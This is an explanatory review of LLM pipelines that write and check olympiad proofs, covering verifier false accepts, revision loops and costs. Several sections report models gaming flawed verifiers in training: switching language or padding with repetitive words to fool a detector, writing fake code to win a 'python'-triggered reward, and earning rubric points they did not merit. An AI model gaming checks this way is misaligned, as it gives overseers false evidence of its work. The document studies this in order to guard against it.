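On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts followed the benchmark's grading guidelines. Yang and colleagues took the scores in the table from the benchmark's leaderboard. In their list, the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached the gold standard at the 2025 IMO scored 89.0% on the basic problems and 65.7% on the advanced ones. DeepSeekMath-V2 was ahead on the basic half and slightly behind on the advanced half.

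Yang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's advanced proofs 64 times. The plain average was 73.8%, well above the experts' 61.9%. When they instead gave a proof 0 if any of its 64 scores was 0, the total fell to 57.7%. This is closer to the experts' figure, but they chose the rule for that reason, so it does not independently confirm the human marks. The 16-point drop does show how much the result can depend on how a grader's scores are combined.

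Later systems built on the same methods. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a general reasoning model, used DeepSeekMath-V2's proof data, reward method and revision loop. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that it scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 102 out of 126 on the 2025 CMO. Yang and colleagues' small model also scored 35 on the 2025 IMO. One of the paper's authors, a former IMO gold medallist, graded its proofs, except for a long geometry solution, which a model graded using a reference solution. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a perfect 120 on the 2025 Putnam for a system that combined reasoning in prose with formal verification.

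The NVIDIA system officially entered the 2026 IMO, and the contest's graders gave its six proofs 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The system's own verifiers had given the same proofs about 32.

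## How revision can end in a wrong proof that the verifier accepts

NVIDIA's verifiers made a small error at the 2026 IMO, giving two extra points. Other pipelines have accepted proofs that were mostly or entirely wrong, and repeated revision can make this more likely. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes two ways revision fails.

Revision can fail in two ways, called a cognitive plateau and a cognitive well. In a plateau, the generator has made some progress but can't finish, so the verifier keeps pointing out flaws and the grade hardly moves. This wastes computation, but the user at least knows that the problem is unsolved. In a well, revision converges on a wrong proof that is coherent enough for the verifier to pass it or to treat its fatal flaws as minor slips, so the search ends with a good grade.

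### Accepted on 28 problems, fully correct on at most seven

The main evidence comes from a test of Huang and Yang's pipeline on IMO-ProofBench Advanced. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using up to 100 parallel runs per problem until at least one returned a proof that had passed five checks. They obtained such a proof for 28 of the 30 problems. Dang and colleagues say that the internal grader had given each of these proofs 7/7 five times, but that most of them were completely wrong.

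Human experts gave the pipeline 52 out of 210 marks, or 24.8%. That is enough for at most seven full solutions, so at least 21 of the 28 accepted proofs did not earn full marks. The pipeline did better than a single call to the same model, which scored 17.6%. But its verifier accepted a proof on nearly every problem, so acceptance was very weak evidence that a proof was right.

The number of attempts probably explains part of this. If each run had a 3% chance of ending in an accepted wrong proof, the chance of getting at least one in 100 runs would be

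1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a system stops at the first accepted proof and its generator can't solve the problem, any proof it returns will be a wrong one that the verifier accepted by mistake.

Dang and colleagues trace the false accepts to a loophole in the grading prompt, but they confirmed it on only one problem. Their own run of the pipeline returned proofs for 15 of the 30 problems. An automatic grader with a reference solution gave 14 of these full marks and the other one 0. (This grader tends to be more generous than human experts, so it may have missed other wrong proofs.)

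The proof that got 0 was about an equation for an unknown function f and was presented as incomplete. It included an argument that 1/x is the only solution that never takes the same value twice, but it did not rule out other kinds of solution. Although Huang and Yang's prompt instructs the model to admit when it can't solve a problem, the verifier seems to have checked whether the partial results were true and not whether they answered the question.

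The verifier accepted this proof in six of 20 further checks, but never accepted it after Dang and colleagues deleted the admission. At a 30% acceptance rate, a proof would pass five independent checks only about once in 400 tries, so this one needed either luck or many chances. The loophole is real, but this one case can't show how many of the 28 proofs got through the same way.

### Why the verifier stops objecting

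The generator and the verifier usually share weights, so the model may miss the same errors when checking that it makes when writing. They sometimes also share a context, which is the text the model has as input. In an extreme case of this, Shao and colleagues found that their generator tended to call its own proofs correct when it wrote and judged them in one response. Even a separate verifier reads each false claim within an argument that makes it look plausible.

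Revision is a third cause, because the generator works from the verifier's objections and so fixes only the flaws that the verifier detects. For example, a draft might have five flaws, four with a 60% chance each of being found in a given check and one with a 5% chance. This draft has almost no chance of passing five checks. After the generator repairs the first four flaws, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%, although the proof may be just as wrong as before.

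Dang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a model learns to get reward without doing the task, although no training takes place here. They think the exchange between the generator and the verifier gradually produces a proof that looks right to a verifier with limited computation. To reduce this effect, their verifier gives the generator only a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions.

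### Why a grade is a poor measure of progress

A verifier may detect that a proof is incomplete without being able to judge how far it is from complete. Suppose a proof relies on one unproved claim. The proof may deserve 6 out of 7 if the claim is true and routine, but 0 if the claim is false, because the whole approach may then fail. A verifier that can't settle the claim has to guess the grade.

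A better draft can also get a lower grade, because a new idea may bring the generator closer to a solution while exposing difficulties that the earlier draft never reached. A system that always keeps the highest-graded proof may then discard an idea needed to solve the problem.

Dang and colleagues saw this on one problem when they removed the part of their pipeline that tests unproved claims. The internal verifier gave 6 out of 7 to a completely incorrect solution, and the generator never improved on it. The full pipeline also made no progress for the first 60% of its run, according to the external grader, but it then proved several of the missing claims and finished with a perfect score.

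### Testing the missing claims separately

The remedy replaces the question "how good is this proof?" with smaller questions that have definite answers:

1. The generator writes four proofs, and a strict verifier lists the gaps in each. The system accepts a proof if it gets 7 out of 7 in three separate checks.
2. If no proof passes, the model picks out up to three unproved claims on which the best proofs depend. It writes each one as a self-contained statement, together with its negation.
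3. Fresh copies of the model try to prove each claim and its negation, without seeing the proof that the claim came from.
4. The system stores any result that it can establish.
5. The generator writes four new proofs. Three of the attempts start from the stored results and earlier work, and the fourth starts from the problem alone, in case the earlier work is misleading.
6. The system repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to three rounds. If it still has no accepted proof, it makes a final attempt to repair the gaps in the best one.

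The attempts in step 3 can turn out in four ways.

| Proof of the claim passes | Proof of the negation passes | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stores the claim as a lemma |
| No | Yes | Stores the negation, which warns the generator off this approach |
| Yes | Yes | Records the claim as unresolved, since one of the proofs must be wrong |
| No | No | Records the claim as unresolved |

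One of the benchmark problems shows how such a claim can help. It asks for all positive numbers r that satisfy a divisibility condition for every positive whole number n. Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number. The condition is then that n always divides

⌊2r⌋ + ⌊4r⌋ + … + ⌊2nr⌋.

The pipeline extracted the claim that, for every α strictly between 0 and 1, some odd n does not divide ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋. When n is odd, the whole-number part of 2r adds only a multiple of n to the sum, so applying the claim to the fractional part of 2r shows that this part is 0. Therefore 2r is a whole number, and the even values of n then force r to be one too. A fresh copy of the model can work on the claim without being given this argument about r.

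The same kind of verifier still checks the lemmas, so a false lemma can get through. Trying to prove the negation of a lemma gives some protection, because if the verifier accepts proofs of both, at least one proof is wrong. This doesn't help if the model accepts a false lemma and fails to prove its negation.

#### Does the remedy work?

To test the remedy, Dang and colleagues removed the claim-testing stage and let the ordinary loop of writing and checking use up to about 2.1 million tokens per problem, as much as the full pipeline used on its hardest problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reduced version scored 34.3% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, compared with 55% for the full pipeline.

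Both scores come from an automatic grader, but the difference is probably too large to be luck. Ten runs of the full pipeline with a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave a 95% confidence interval of 49.1% to 56.1% for the average score, which implies that single runs typically land about 5 points from the average. If Gemini 2.5 Pro varies similarly, the 21-point gap is about three times the typical difference between two single runs.

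The test doesn't show whether writing out the missing claims is enough or whether the fresh context is essential. In a second experiment on the effect of context, the model tried to settle each of 73 extracted claims both with and without the original problem and two earlier drafts in view. It settled 30 claims without that material and 25 with it.

Dang and colleagues emphasise that 20 of the 30 claims the model settled without the extra text were not settled with it. But the totals imply that the model also settled 15 claims only with the extra text. If the text had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur by chance about half the time. The extra text also made the prompts much longer, which can hurt performance whatever the text contains. Shared context plausibly contributes to wells, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

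Extra rounds of claim-testing did not reliably help either. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, the pipeline scored 52.4% with one round, 58.1% with three and 47.6% with six, and these differences could all be noise.

### When a less accurate verifier works better

A verifier that agrees more often with human grades is not always better for a pipeline. Dang and colleagues compared three graders, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench. In the table, accuracy is the share of proofs that a grader puts in the right class (correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect). For the error rates, a score of 6 or 7 counts as acceptance.

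| Grader | Accuracy | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict verifier | 28.1% | 17.2% | 26.1% |
| Strict verifier, shown three of the pipeline's own attempts | 49.8% | 26.9% | 8.8% |
| Benchmark's grader, shown a reference solution | 59.4% | 31.7% | 6.2% |

The strict verifier's accuracy is barely above the 25% that random guessing would give with four classes of equal size. Much of the shortfall comes from confusing incorrect proofs with partial ones, which doesn't affect whether the pipeline accepts them. With those two classes combined, its accuracy rises to 53.7%, still well below the 73.5% of the benchmark's grader. But it makes the fewest false accepts, and Dang and colleagues say it worked better in their pipeline than the version that was given earlier attempts, though they report no pipeline scores for that comparison.

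A false accept ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false reject only leads to another round. Moshkov and colleagues designed NVIDIA's system on this principle. Its panel of two models makes 16 checks, and a proof must pass all 16. On 300 proofs chosen to include many difficult cases, this rule accepted only 1.1% of the flawed proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring 14 passes instead raised false accepts to 17.0% and lowered false rejects to 59.4%.

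Suppose these rates apply and one candidate proof in 20 is correct. The strict rule accepts about one candidate in 50, and nearly half of those are correct. The looser rule accepts about one in five or six, but only 11% of those are correct. The strict rule helps here only if the system can keep searching.

### What happens when the verifier's mistakes enter training

When the verifier accepts a wrong proof during training, the search ends and the generator learns to produce more proofs like it. The effect depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random or follow a pattern that the generator can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a reliable answer-checker and using it to train two fairly small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

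| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Delay, then nearly normal results |
| Rejecting right answers written in a common format | Delay, then nearly normal results |
| Rejecting all answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepting wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls below its normal level |
| Accepting any response that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below its normal level |
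| Accepting any response that contains "python" | Accuracy collapses to nearly zero |

Systematic false rejects mostly cause delays because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

Systematic false accepts did lasting damage. A checker that accepted nearly correct answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. False accepts triggered by the word "python" were worse, because the model began to write imitation code followed by an invented result and stopped doing the arithmetic.

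Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial rate of false accepts but made the final results worse, apparently because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. Testing a proof verifier on a fixed set of proofs could miss a similar danger.

Using the true checker at every tenth step largely prevented the stalling, but it had to be used at every second step to prevent the collapse. A human expert is the closest thing to a true checker for proofs. DeepSeek's expert labels may have played a similar role in the earlier rounds of its training.

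The experiment used planted errors that were easy to find. A proof verifier's blind spots may be much harder to exploit, but they can also be simple. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a toy task in which the model has to replace six digits by a rule, but the verifier checks only the last replacement. An answer with five mistakes can therefore earn the same reward as a fully correct one. A proof verifier that checks the conclusion more carefully than the middle of the argument would create a similar incentive.

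#### Evidence from language-model graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied real graders on medical and science questions. They trained a small model against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then judged which of the newly rewarded points the answers had earned.

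With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. All three panel members rejected 39% of the newly rewarded points in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. The stronger grader reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The graders often gave credit for content that an answer only implied or for meeting half of a two-part requirement. This resembles the gap-filling that Naik and colleagues saw in small proof verifiers.

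A verifier's rejections can be much more reliable than its acceptances. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), two small models checked their own answers to olympiad problems. About 96 to 97% of the answers they rejected were wrong, but so were 44 to 46% of those they accepted. The models rejected only 9 to 13% of all their wrong answers.

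Xu and colleagues therefore trained the models only to avoid rejected answers, without rewarding accepted ones. This clearly helped on coding and logic tasks, where programs checked the answers. On the olympiad problems, the smaller model's chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 75.3%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary training. The larger model's chance was 76.5%, compared with 77.0%. Withholding rewards for accepted answers does little good if the verifier rarely rejects wrong ones.

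Training a proof writer against an imperfect verifier does not always go badly. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model based on Alibaba's Qwen3 against GPT-OSS-20B, which graded each proof with a detailed marking scheme for that problem. Gemini 3 Pro then graded the finished model. After an initial stage of imitation, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on one set of proof problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on IMO-ProofBench only from 39.5% to 40.0%.

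An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses. The evaluator and Gemini disagreed substantially on one problem, where the evaluator judged a long calculation incorrect. This is encouraging, but the evaluator checked Gemini's grades, not those of the grader used in training, which the model would be most likely to exploit.

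*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) proposes a way to predict which flaws a model in training will exploit in a language-model judge, so that developers can screen judges before using them.

### Does a verifier from another family make different mistakes?

If a verifier accepts wrong proofs partly because it shares the generator's weights, a verifier from another developer should make fewer of the generator's mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine sets of short-answer questions. Filtering answers with a verifier raised accuracy most when the verifier came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

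Apart from any shared blind spots, another check by the same model may have added less because the models had already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their responses and DeepSeek models in 73%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) better isolates the effect of shared blind spots by looking only at wrong answers. On medical image questions, all six models tested accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even though they did not know who had written each answer. The comparison accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

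Neither study used proofs, and the evidence from proofs is less consistent. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were hard for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself to catch.

Combining differently trained verifiers can help even when they come from the same model family. The NVIDIA panel combines the reinforcement-learning and imitation-trained versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. In the test on 300 proofs, the imitation-trained version on its own accepted eight flawed proofs, and the reinforcement-learning version rejected six of those. The original model, which is more lenient, would have rejected only two of the eight.

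One of the two remaining proofs had a minor fault. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and claimed an optimum that an explicit counterexample refutes. This proof passed all 24 checks by the three versions of the model, but the jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 caught the error and gave the proof 0.

But changing model families doesn't remove every shared error. Moshkov and colleagues used the same jury to grade the proofs from the 2026 IMO, and it also gave about two points too many. The NVIDIA panel and the jury both gave too much credit on the same two problems. The panel had not fully accepted either proof, so these were errors in partial marks, not false accepts. However, the 1.1% false-accept rate was measured against the jury's grades, so if the panel and the jury both missed a flaw in a proof, accepting that proof would have counted as correct.

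Such overlaps may become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer, or use the same base architecture. Comparing their verdicts can't catch all of these errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that contradictions can reveal some shared errors, but models that consistently make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

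## What a pipeline costs compared with a stronger single model

Dang and colleagues price Gemini 2.5 Pro at $10 per million output tokens, so a single call that uses all 32,768 of its reasoning tokens costs about 33 cents. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, single calls to this model earned 17.6% of the marks. A user who wants better proofs can spend more in four ways:

- Use a larger or newer model, which often charges more per token.
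- Let the model reason for longer within one call.
- Sample many solutions and take a vote. This needs a final answer to count, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely look alike.
- Run a pipeline. If it writes n proofs and checks each of them m times, one round takes n(1 + m) calls.

These can also be combined, and the choice of model affects the price of the other three.

### Training costs and costs per problem

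Some pipelines cost a lot before they solve their first problem. DeepSeek paid for expert labels and several rounds of training, though Shao and colleagues give no total cost. Qu and colleagues needed 11 computing nodes for reinforcement learning on a model with only 4 billion parameters, seven to write proofs and four to update the model. The pipelines built by Dang and colleagues and by Huang and Yang use existing models, so nearly all of their cost comes from working on problems.

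If training costs T dollars and the system then works on N problems at c dollars each, the average cost per problem is

T/N + c.

A $1 million training run would add $1,000 per problem if spread over 1,000 problems, but 10 cents if spread over 10 million. Training can therefore make sense for a company that serves many users but be far too expensive for a research group with 30 problems. The prices below exclude training costs, except for any share that a developer recovers through its token prices.

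### The price of DeepSeek's large search

Dang and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's large search could cost over $3,000 per problem. They multiply 64 proofs by 64 checks and 16 rounds to get 65,536 calls, which would use about 8.4 billion tokens if each call reached the limit of 128,000. They apply the price of DeepSeek-V3.2, the most similar model available from a hosting service. Their estimate implies a price of about 36 cents per million tokens.

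This is the maximum for that number of calls, because it assumes every call uses its full token limit and no proof passes early. Checks can be much shorter. In the tests for *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, an ordinary grading call to GPT-5.4 mini produced about 3,900 tokens per olympiad proof, or 3% of DeepSeek's limit. A model trained to check proofs at length would use more.

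However, 65,536 may be too few calls. The search can write 512 revised proofs per round, not 64, and Shao and colleagues don't say how many checks each revision gets. Each one must get some, because the search ranks proofs by their average score and stops early only when one passes 64 checks. If every revision gets all 64, the count is as follows:

- The first set of proofs takes 64 × 65 = 4,160 calls.
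- Each round of revision takes 512 × 65 = 33,280 calls.
- With 16 rounds of revision, the total is 536,640 calls.

At the token limit, that is about 69 billion tokens and $25,000 per problem, eight times the original estimate.

Huang and Yang's pipeline gives some idea of how far actual spending falls below such ceilings. Its maximum in the IMO-ProofBench test was 100 runs of 30 rounds, with two calls per round and 32,000 tokens per call, or $1,920 per problem. Dang and colleagues estimated from their own runs that 100 runs actually cost about $372, or 19% of the maximum. If DeepSeek's search also used 19% of its ceiling, a problem would cost about $600 by the first count and $4,800 by the second. The two pipelines are too different for this to be more than a rough guide, but it shows that the $3,000 figure could be too high or too low.

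The search is still expensive, even though tokens have become cheaper since then. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system for writing formal proofs, lists DeepSeek's off-peak price for its Flash model as 60 cents per million output tokens. At that price, 8.4 billion tokens would cost about $5,000. Input is cheaper, at 15 cents per million tokens on the same list, or 0.3 cents if it repeats text that the service has already stored. All 64 checks of a proof start from the same text, so nearly all of their cost comes from the analyses that the model writes.

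### Cheaper pipelines on the same problems

Dang and colleagues' own pipeline costs much less, partly because it works on only four proofs at a time. For most models they report the total cost of all 30 problems in IMO-ProofBench Advanced, and this table shows that total divided by 30.

| Pipeline and model | Share of marks | Grader | Price per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | Human experts | About $372 |
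| DeepSeekMath-V2, large search | 61.9% | Human experts | Unknown, ceiling of $3,000 or more |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | Automatic | $41 |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Flash | 53%, average of ten runs | Automatic | $6 |
| Dang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | Automatic | About $9 |

In the same pipeline, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost less than a quarter as much. One likely reason for the lower cost is that a stronger model finds an acceptable proof sooner, which ends the search earlier. The search also ends earlier on easier problems. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, one run of the pipeline cost $4.54 per problem on the basic half of the benchmark and $14 to $17 on the advanced half.

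Dang and colleagues also compared the pipeline with a single call to the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.8% with a single call and 85.7% with the pipeline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 15.2% to 66.7%. These figures are percentages of the available marks, so a pipeline that earned 6 out of 7 on every problem would also score 85.7% without producing a single complete proof. An automatic grader assigned the marks, and its scores have differed from those of human experts by about 15 points on at least one system.

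A single call is also a very cheap baseline. The pipeline cost $41 per problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would pay for about 125 full-length single calls. The equal-budget test described earlier suggests that the extra calls alone would not have been enough, at least in an ordinary loop of writing and checking.

For many users, a fairer comparison is between a cheap model in a pipeline and a single call to a better model. On ProofBench, a separate set of 145 competition problems, Dang and colleagues' pipeline scored 80.3% with Gemini 3.0 Flash, their cheapest model. A single call to the stronger Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.7%, and DeepSeekMath-V2 without its large search scored 60.6%. Dang and colleagues took the single-call scores from Qu and colleagues, so differences in grading could account for some of the gap.

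The pipeline also scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on IMO-AnswerBench, 91.3% to 83.2%. Running all 400 problems cost about $1,000, or $2.50 each. The pipeline is slower than a search that runs most of its calls in parallel, because each stage has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### Stronger single models

The single models in that comparison are from early 2026 or before. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers. The model receives the definitions and earlier results it needs, in up to 10,000 tokens, and must write the missing proof. A cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, then compares the attempt with the published proof four times and accepts it if it passes at least three times. This grader agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 test proofs.

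| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 52% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68% |
| Colosseum, choosing between its two runs | 71.0% |

Colosseum, an internal Google pipeline, tries several strategies for a proof, splits the theorem into smaller problems, solves them, then assembles and revises the result. It added 24 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but a pipeline with either Gemini model still did worse than GPT-5.6 Pro on its own.

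The 71% comes from running Colosseum in full twice on every theorem, once with each Gemini model. The second model then writes eight independent critiques of the first model's proof. If it judges the proof correct in at most half of them, the system submits the second model's proof instead. This selection method works very well, since at least one run produced an accepted proof for 217 theorems, and the system submitted an accepted proof for 213 of them.

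GPT-5.6 Pro proved 204 theorems, nine fewer than the combined system. The grader may be wrong on up to a tenth of the proofs, so this difference is too small to establish which is better. Other cutoffs for the eight critiques gave scores from 68.3% to 71.0%, which puts the reported figure at the top of the range. Paparas and colleagues list accuracy but not prices, so it is unclear whether two Colosseum runs cost more or less than one call to GPT-5.6 Pro.

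Counting calls is also an unreliable way to compare the cost of a pipeline with that of a single model. An outside user may see only one call to a system but pay for everything it does internally. Dang and colleagues describe the systems that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 as customised pipelines around models trained to think in parallel. Deep Think's score of 52% is close to what Colosseum achieved with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so what looks like a better single model may partly be a pipeline that the developer runs internally.

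Opus 5, reasoning in a single call, used up its 128,000 tokens without giving an answer on 162 of the 300 theorems. It proved about 98, or roughly 71% of the 138 it finished, although these were probably the easier ones. A pipeline could have carried the model's partial work into another call.

### Checking or more attempts

The model calls that a pipeline uses for checking could instead generate more attempts. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared these two uses on the 2025 AIME, where answers are numbers. An open model with 32 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a much smaller model gave each one a single score, with no written analysis.

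| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.9% |
| Most common answer among 32 attempts | 66.6% |
| Attempt with the highest score among 32 | 60.8% |
| Votes and scores combined | 69.1% |

Picking the highest score did worse than a simple vote, because a large set of attempts often includes a wrong one that the small model scores highly. The combined method averages the scores of all attempts that share an answer and penalises answers that few attempts reached. The scoring added only about 2% to the computation.

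Montgomery and colleagues also tested a verifier that writes out its reasoning, as the verifiers in proof pipelines do. Using this verifier to check 32 solutions once took about one and a half times as much computation as writing them. On one graphics processor, writing the 32 solutions took 24 minutes and checking each twice took another 57. The small scorer took less than two seconds.

At 13.8 minutes per problem, the combined method was 15.3 points more accurate than written verification. Its lead fell to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, and beyond 22.5 minutes written verification was ahead. Checking can't help until at least one attempt is right, so early computation is better used on attempts. Once further attempts rarely produce a new right answer, the harder task is to recognise the right one, and careful checks become worthwhile. An earlier analysis that Montgomery and colleagues cite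 was less favourable to written verification, which needed up to eight times as much computation as voting just to match it, and gained little even with 128 times as much.

These results apply only partly to proofs. Voting, the strongest cheap method, isn't available, so some kind of checker has to choose between proofs. A single score also gives the generator no information about what to revise.

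If one check costs r times as much as writing a proof, then m checks cost as much as writing mr more proofs. For the AIME verifier, r is about 1.5, so two checks cost about as much as three more attempts. If checks are short enough that r is 0.05, 64 checks cost about as much as three attempts.

Checking olympiad proofs can be very cheap. The ordinary grading calls in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* cost $30 for 1,600 checks, or about 2 cents each, while its block-by-block checker cost about 17 cents per proof. Using the cheap check on every proof and the expensive one only on those that pass can save money, but the cheap check will sometimes reject a sound proof that the expensive one would have accepted.

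### Which model to put in the pipeline

Formal proofs give cleaner cost data because a program checks whether each proof is valid, so false accepts hardly matter. *Numina Fuse* (2026) tested seven models on 52 lemmas and calculated each model's cost per proved lemma, including spending on failed attempts. All seven proved between 45 and 52 lemmas, but their costs per proved lemma differed by more than a factor of ten. The paper's system therefore gives most of the proof search to cheap models and has a stronger one coordinate the work.

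Strong models become worth their price on the hardest problems. In *h1* (2026), the model Leanstral 1.5 was the cheapest way to solve up to 72 of 100 undergraduate competition problems. Solving more, up to 99, required the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A cheap model with a larger budget can sometimes do the same job as a pipeline for about the same money. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the cheap GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first and Claude Opus took over where it failed. The ten most expensive theorems cost $33.09 this way. The cheap Claude Haiku 5.5, at its highest effort setting, proved the same ten on its own for $34.64. With only ten theorems and one attempt at each, the difference is too small to show which approach is cheaper.

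### When a pipeline is worth its price

For proofs in ordinary prose, a price per attempt leaves out the damage done by wrong proofs that look right. A simple way to include it is to add two amounts:

c + pH,

where c is the cost of an attempt, p is the chance that it ends in a false accept, and H is the harm that a false accept does, in dollars. H should at least cover the time that someone spends finding the mistake. On its own, this sum favours a system that never accepts anything, so it also has to be divided by s, the chance of getting a correct proof:

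cost per correct proof = (c + pH) / s.

Suppose a user is choosing between two single model calls and a pipeline. The figures here are invented but plausible. Neither single call includes a check, so each wrong proof counts as a false accept. The pipeline returns nothing for 10% of problems.

| | Cheap single call | Strong single call | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (c) | $1 | $5 | $9 |
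| Chance of a correct proof (s) | 30% | 68% | 80% |
| Chance of a false accept (p) | 70% | 32% | 10% |
| Cost per correct proof if H = $0 | **$3.30** | $7.40 | $11.30 |
| Cost per correct proof if H = $5 | $15.00 | **$9.70** | $11.90 |
| Cost per correct proof if H = $100 | $237 | $54 | **$24** |

The best choice depends on H, the cost of a false accept. The cheap call is best if a program can test the result for free, the strong call is best when H is between about $2 and $11, and the pipeline is best above that. An hour of a mathematician's time costs far more than $11, so the pipeline is best whenever a person has to find the errors.

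The result depends heavily on p, and a pipeline's internal grades are a poor way to estimate it. External grades on similar problems are a better way. With Huang and Yang's pipeline, at least 21 of the 30 IMO-ProofBench problems ended in a false accept, so p was 70% or more. That is no better than the cheap call in the example, at hundreds of times the price. The formula also describes an average over many problems. If a model cannot solve a particular problem, s is 0 for that problem and more attempts will not help.

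A user can also pay an expert to check only the doubtful proofs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy of this kind has two thresholds, if the cheap check's score is the true probability that the answer is correct. The policy accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the expensive check.

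Whether a proof is worth an expert check depends on w, the probability that it is sound. Accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − w)H, where H is the loss from accepting a flawed proof. Rejecting it unchecked has an expected loss of wV, where V is the value of a sound proof. The expert check costs a fixed amount k. If k is $100, H is $1,000 and V is $400, accepting is cheapest when w is above 0.9 and rejecting is cheapest when w is below 0.25, so the expert reads only the proofs in between.

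In practice the scores are rarely true probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results come in. They also send a few randomly chosen accepted and rejected answers to the resource-intensive check. Without this sample, the system could not detect that it was accepting wrong answers with high scores. On small Sudoku puzzles, their method reached 43.1% accuracy with 2.87 resource-intensive checks per puzzle, while checking everything took 5.32 and reached 44.2%. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems in the test, where the scores were less decisive. There the method used 2 checks per problem instead of 2.8 and reached 60% accuracy instead of 63.5%.

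### How a pipeline's gains move into the next model

The comparison between pipelines and single models keeps changing, partly because developers train new models on pipeline output, as DeepSeek does between its training rounds. The new model can then do in one call some of what previously took several. This shifts cost from c, the cost per problem, to T, the cost of training, which favours users with many problems.

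Qu and colleagues passed these gains on to a far smaller model. They had DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters, write about 7,500 proofs for 4,300 olympiad problems, then trained their 4-billion-parameter model to imitate them. They generated the proofs with ordinary calls to DeepSeekMath-V2 rather than its large search, so what the small model learned came from DeepSeek's training pipeline. They removed incomplete outputs but kept incorrect proofs, because these could still teach the model how to write a proof.

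Running the finished model in a pipeline with up to 2 million tokens per problem raised its score on the full IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 57%. So a model trained on another model's proofs can still improve a lot when run in a pipeline.

Training can increase that gain. Qu and colleagues trained one version of the model to work in cycles, summarising its progress and continuing from the summary. In a single cycle, this version did about as well as one without the training, but it improved more over further cycles.

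Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested how much of a pipeline's work one model can learn to do alone. In their pipeline, a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote many solutions to a competition problem, then combined them in stages into one. With 85 calls to the model, the pipeline reached 43.6% accuracy. They turned these runs into long transcripts and trained the same model to produce one in a single pass. Its accuracy levelled off at about 36%. Letting the training adjust more parameters added only 2.2 points, but a model with 4 billion parameters matched the pipeline's accuracy.

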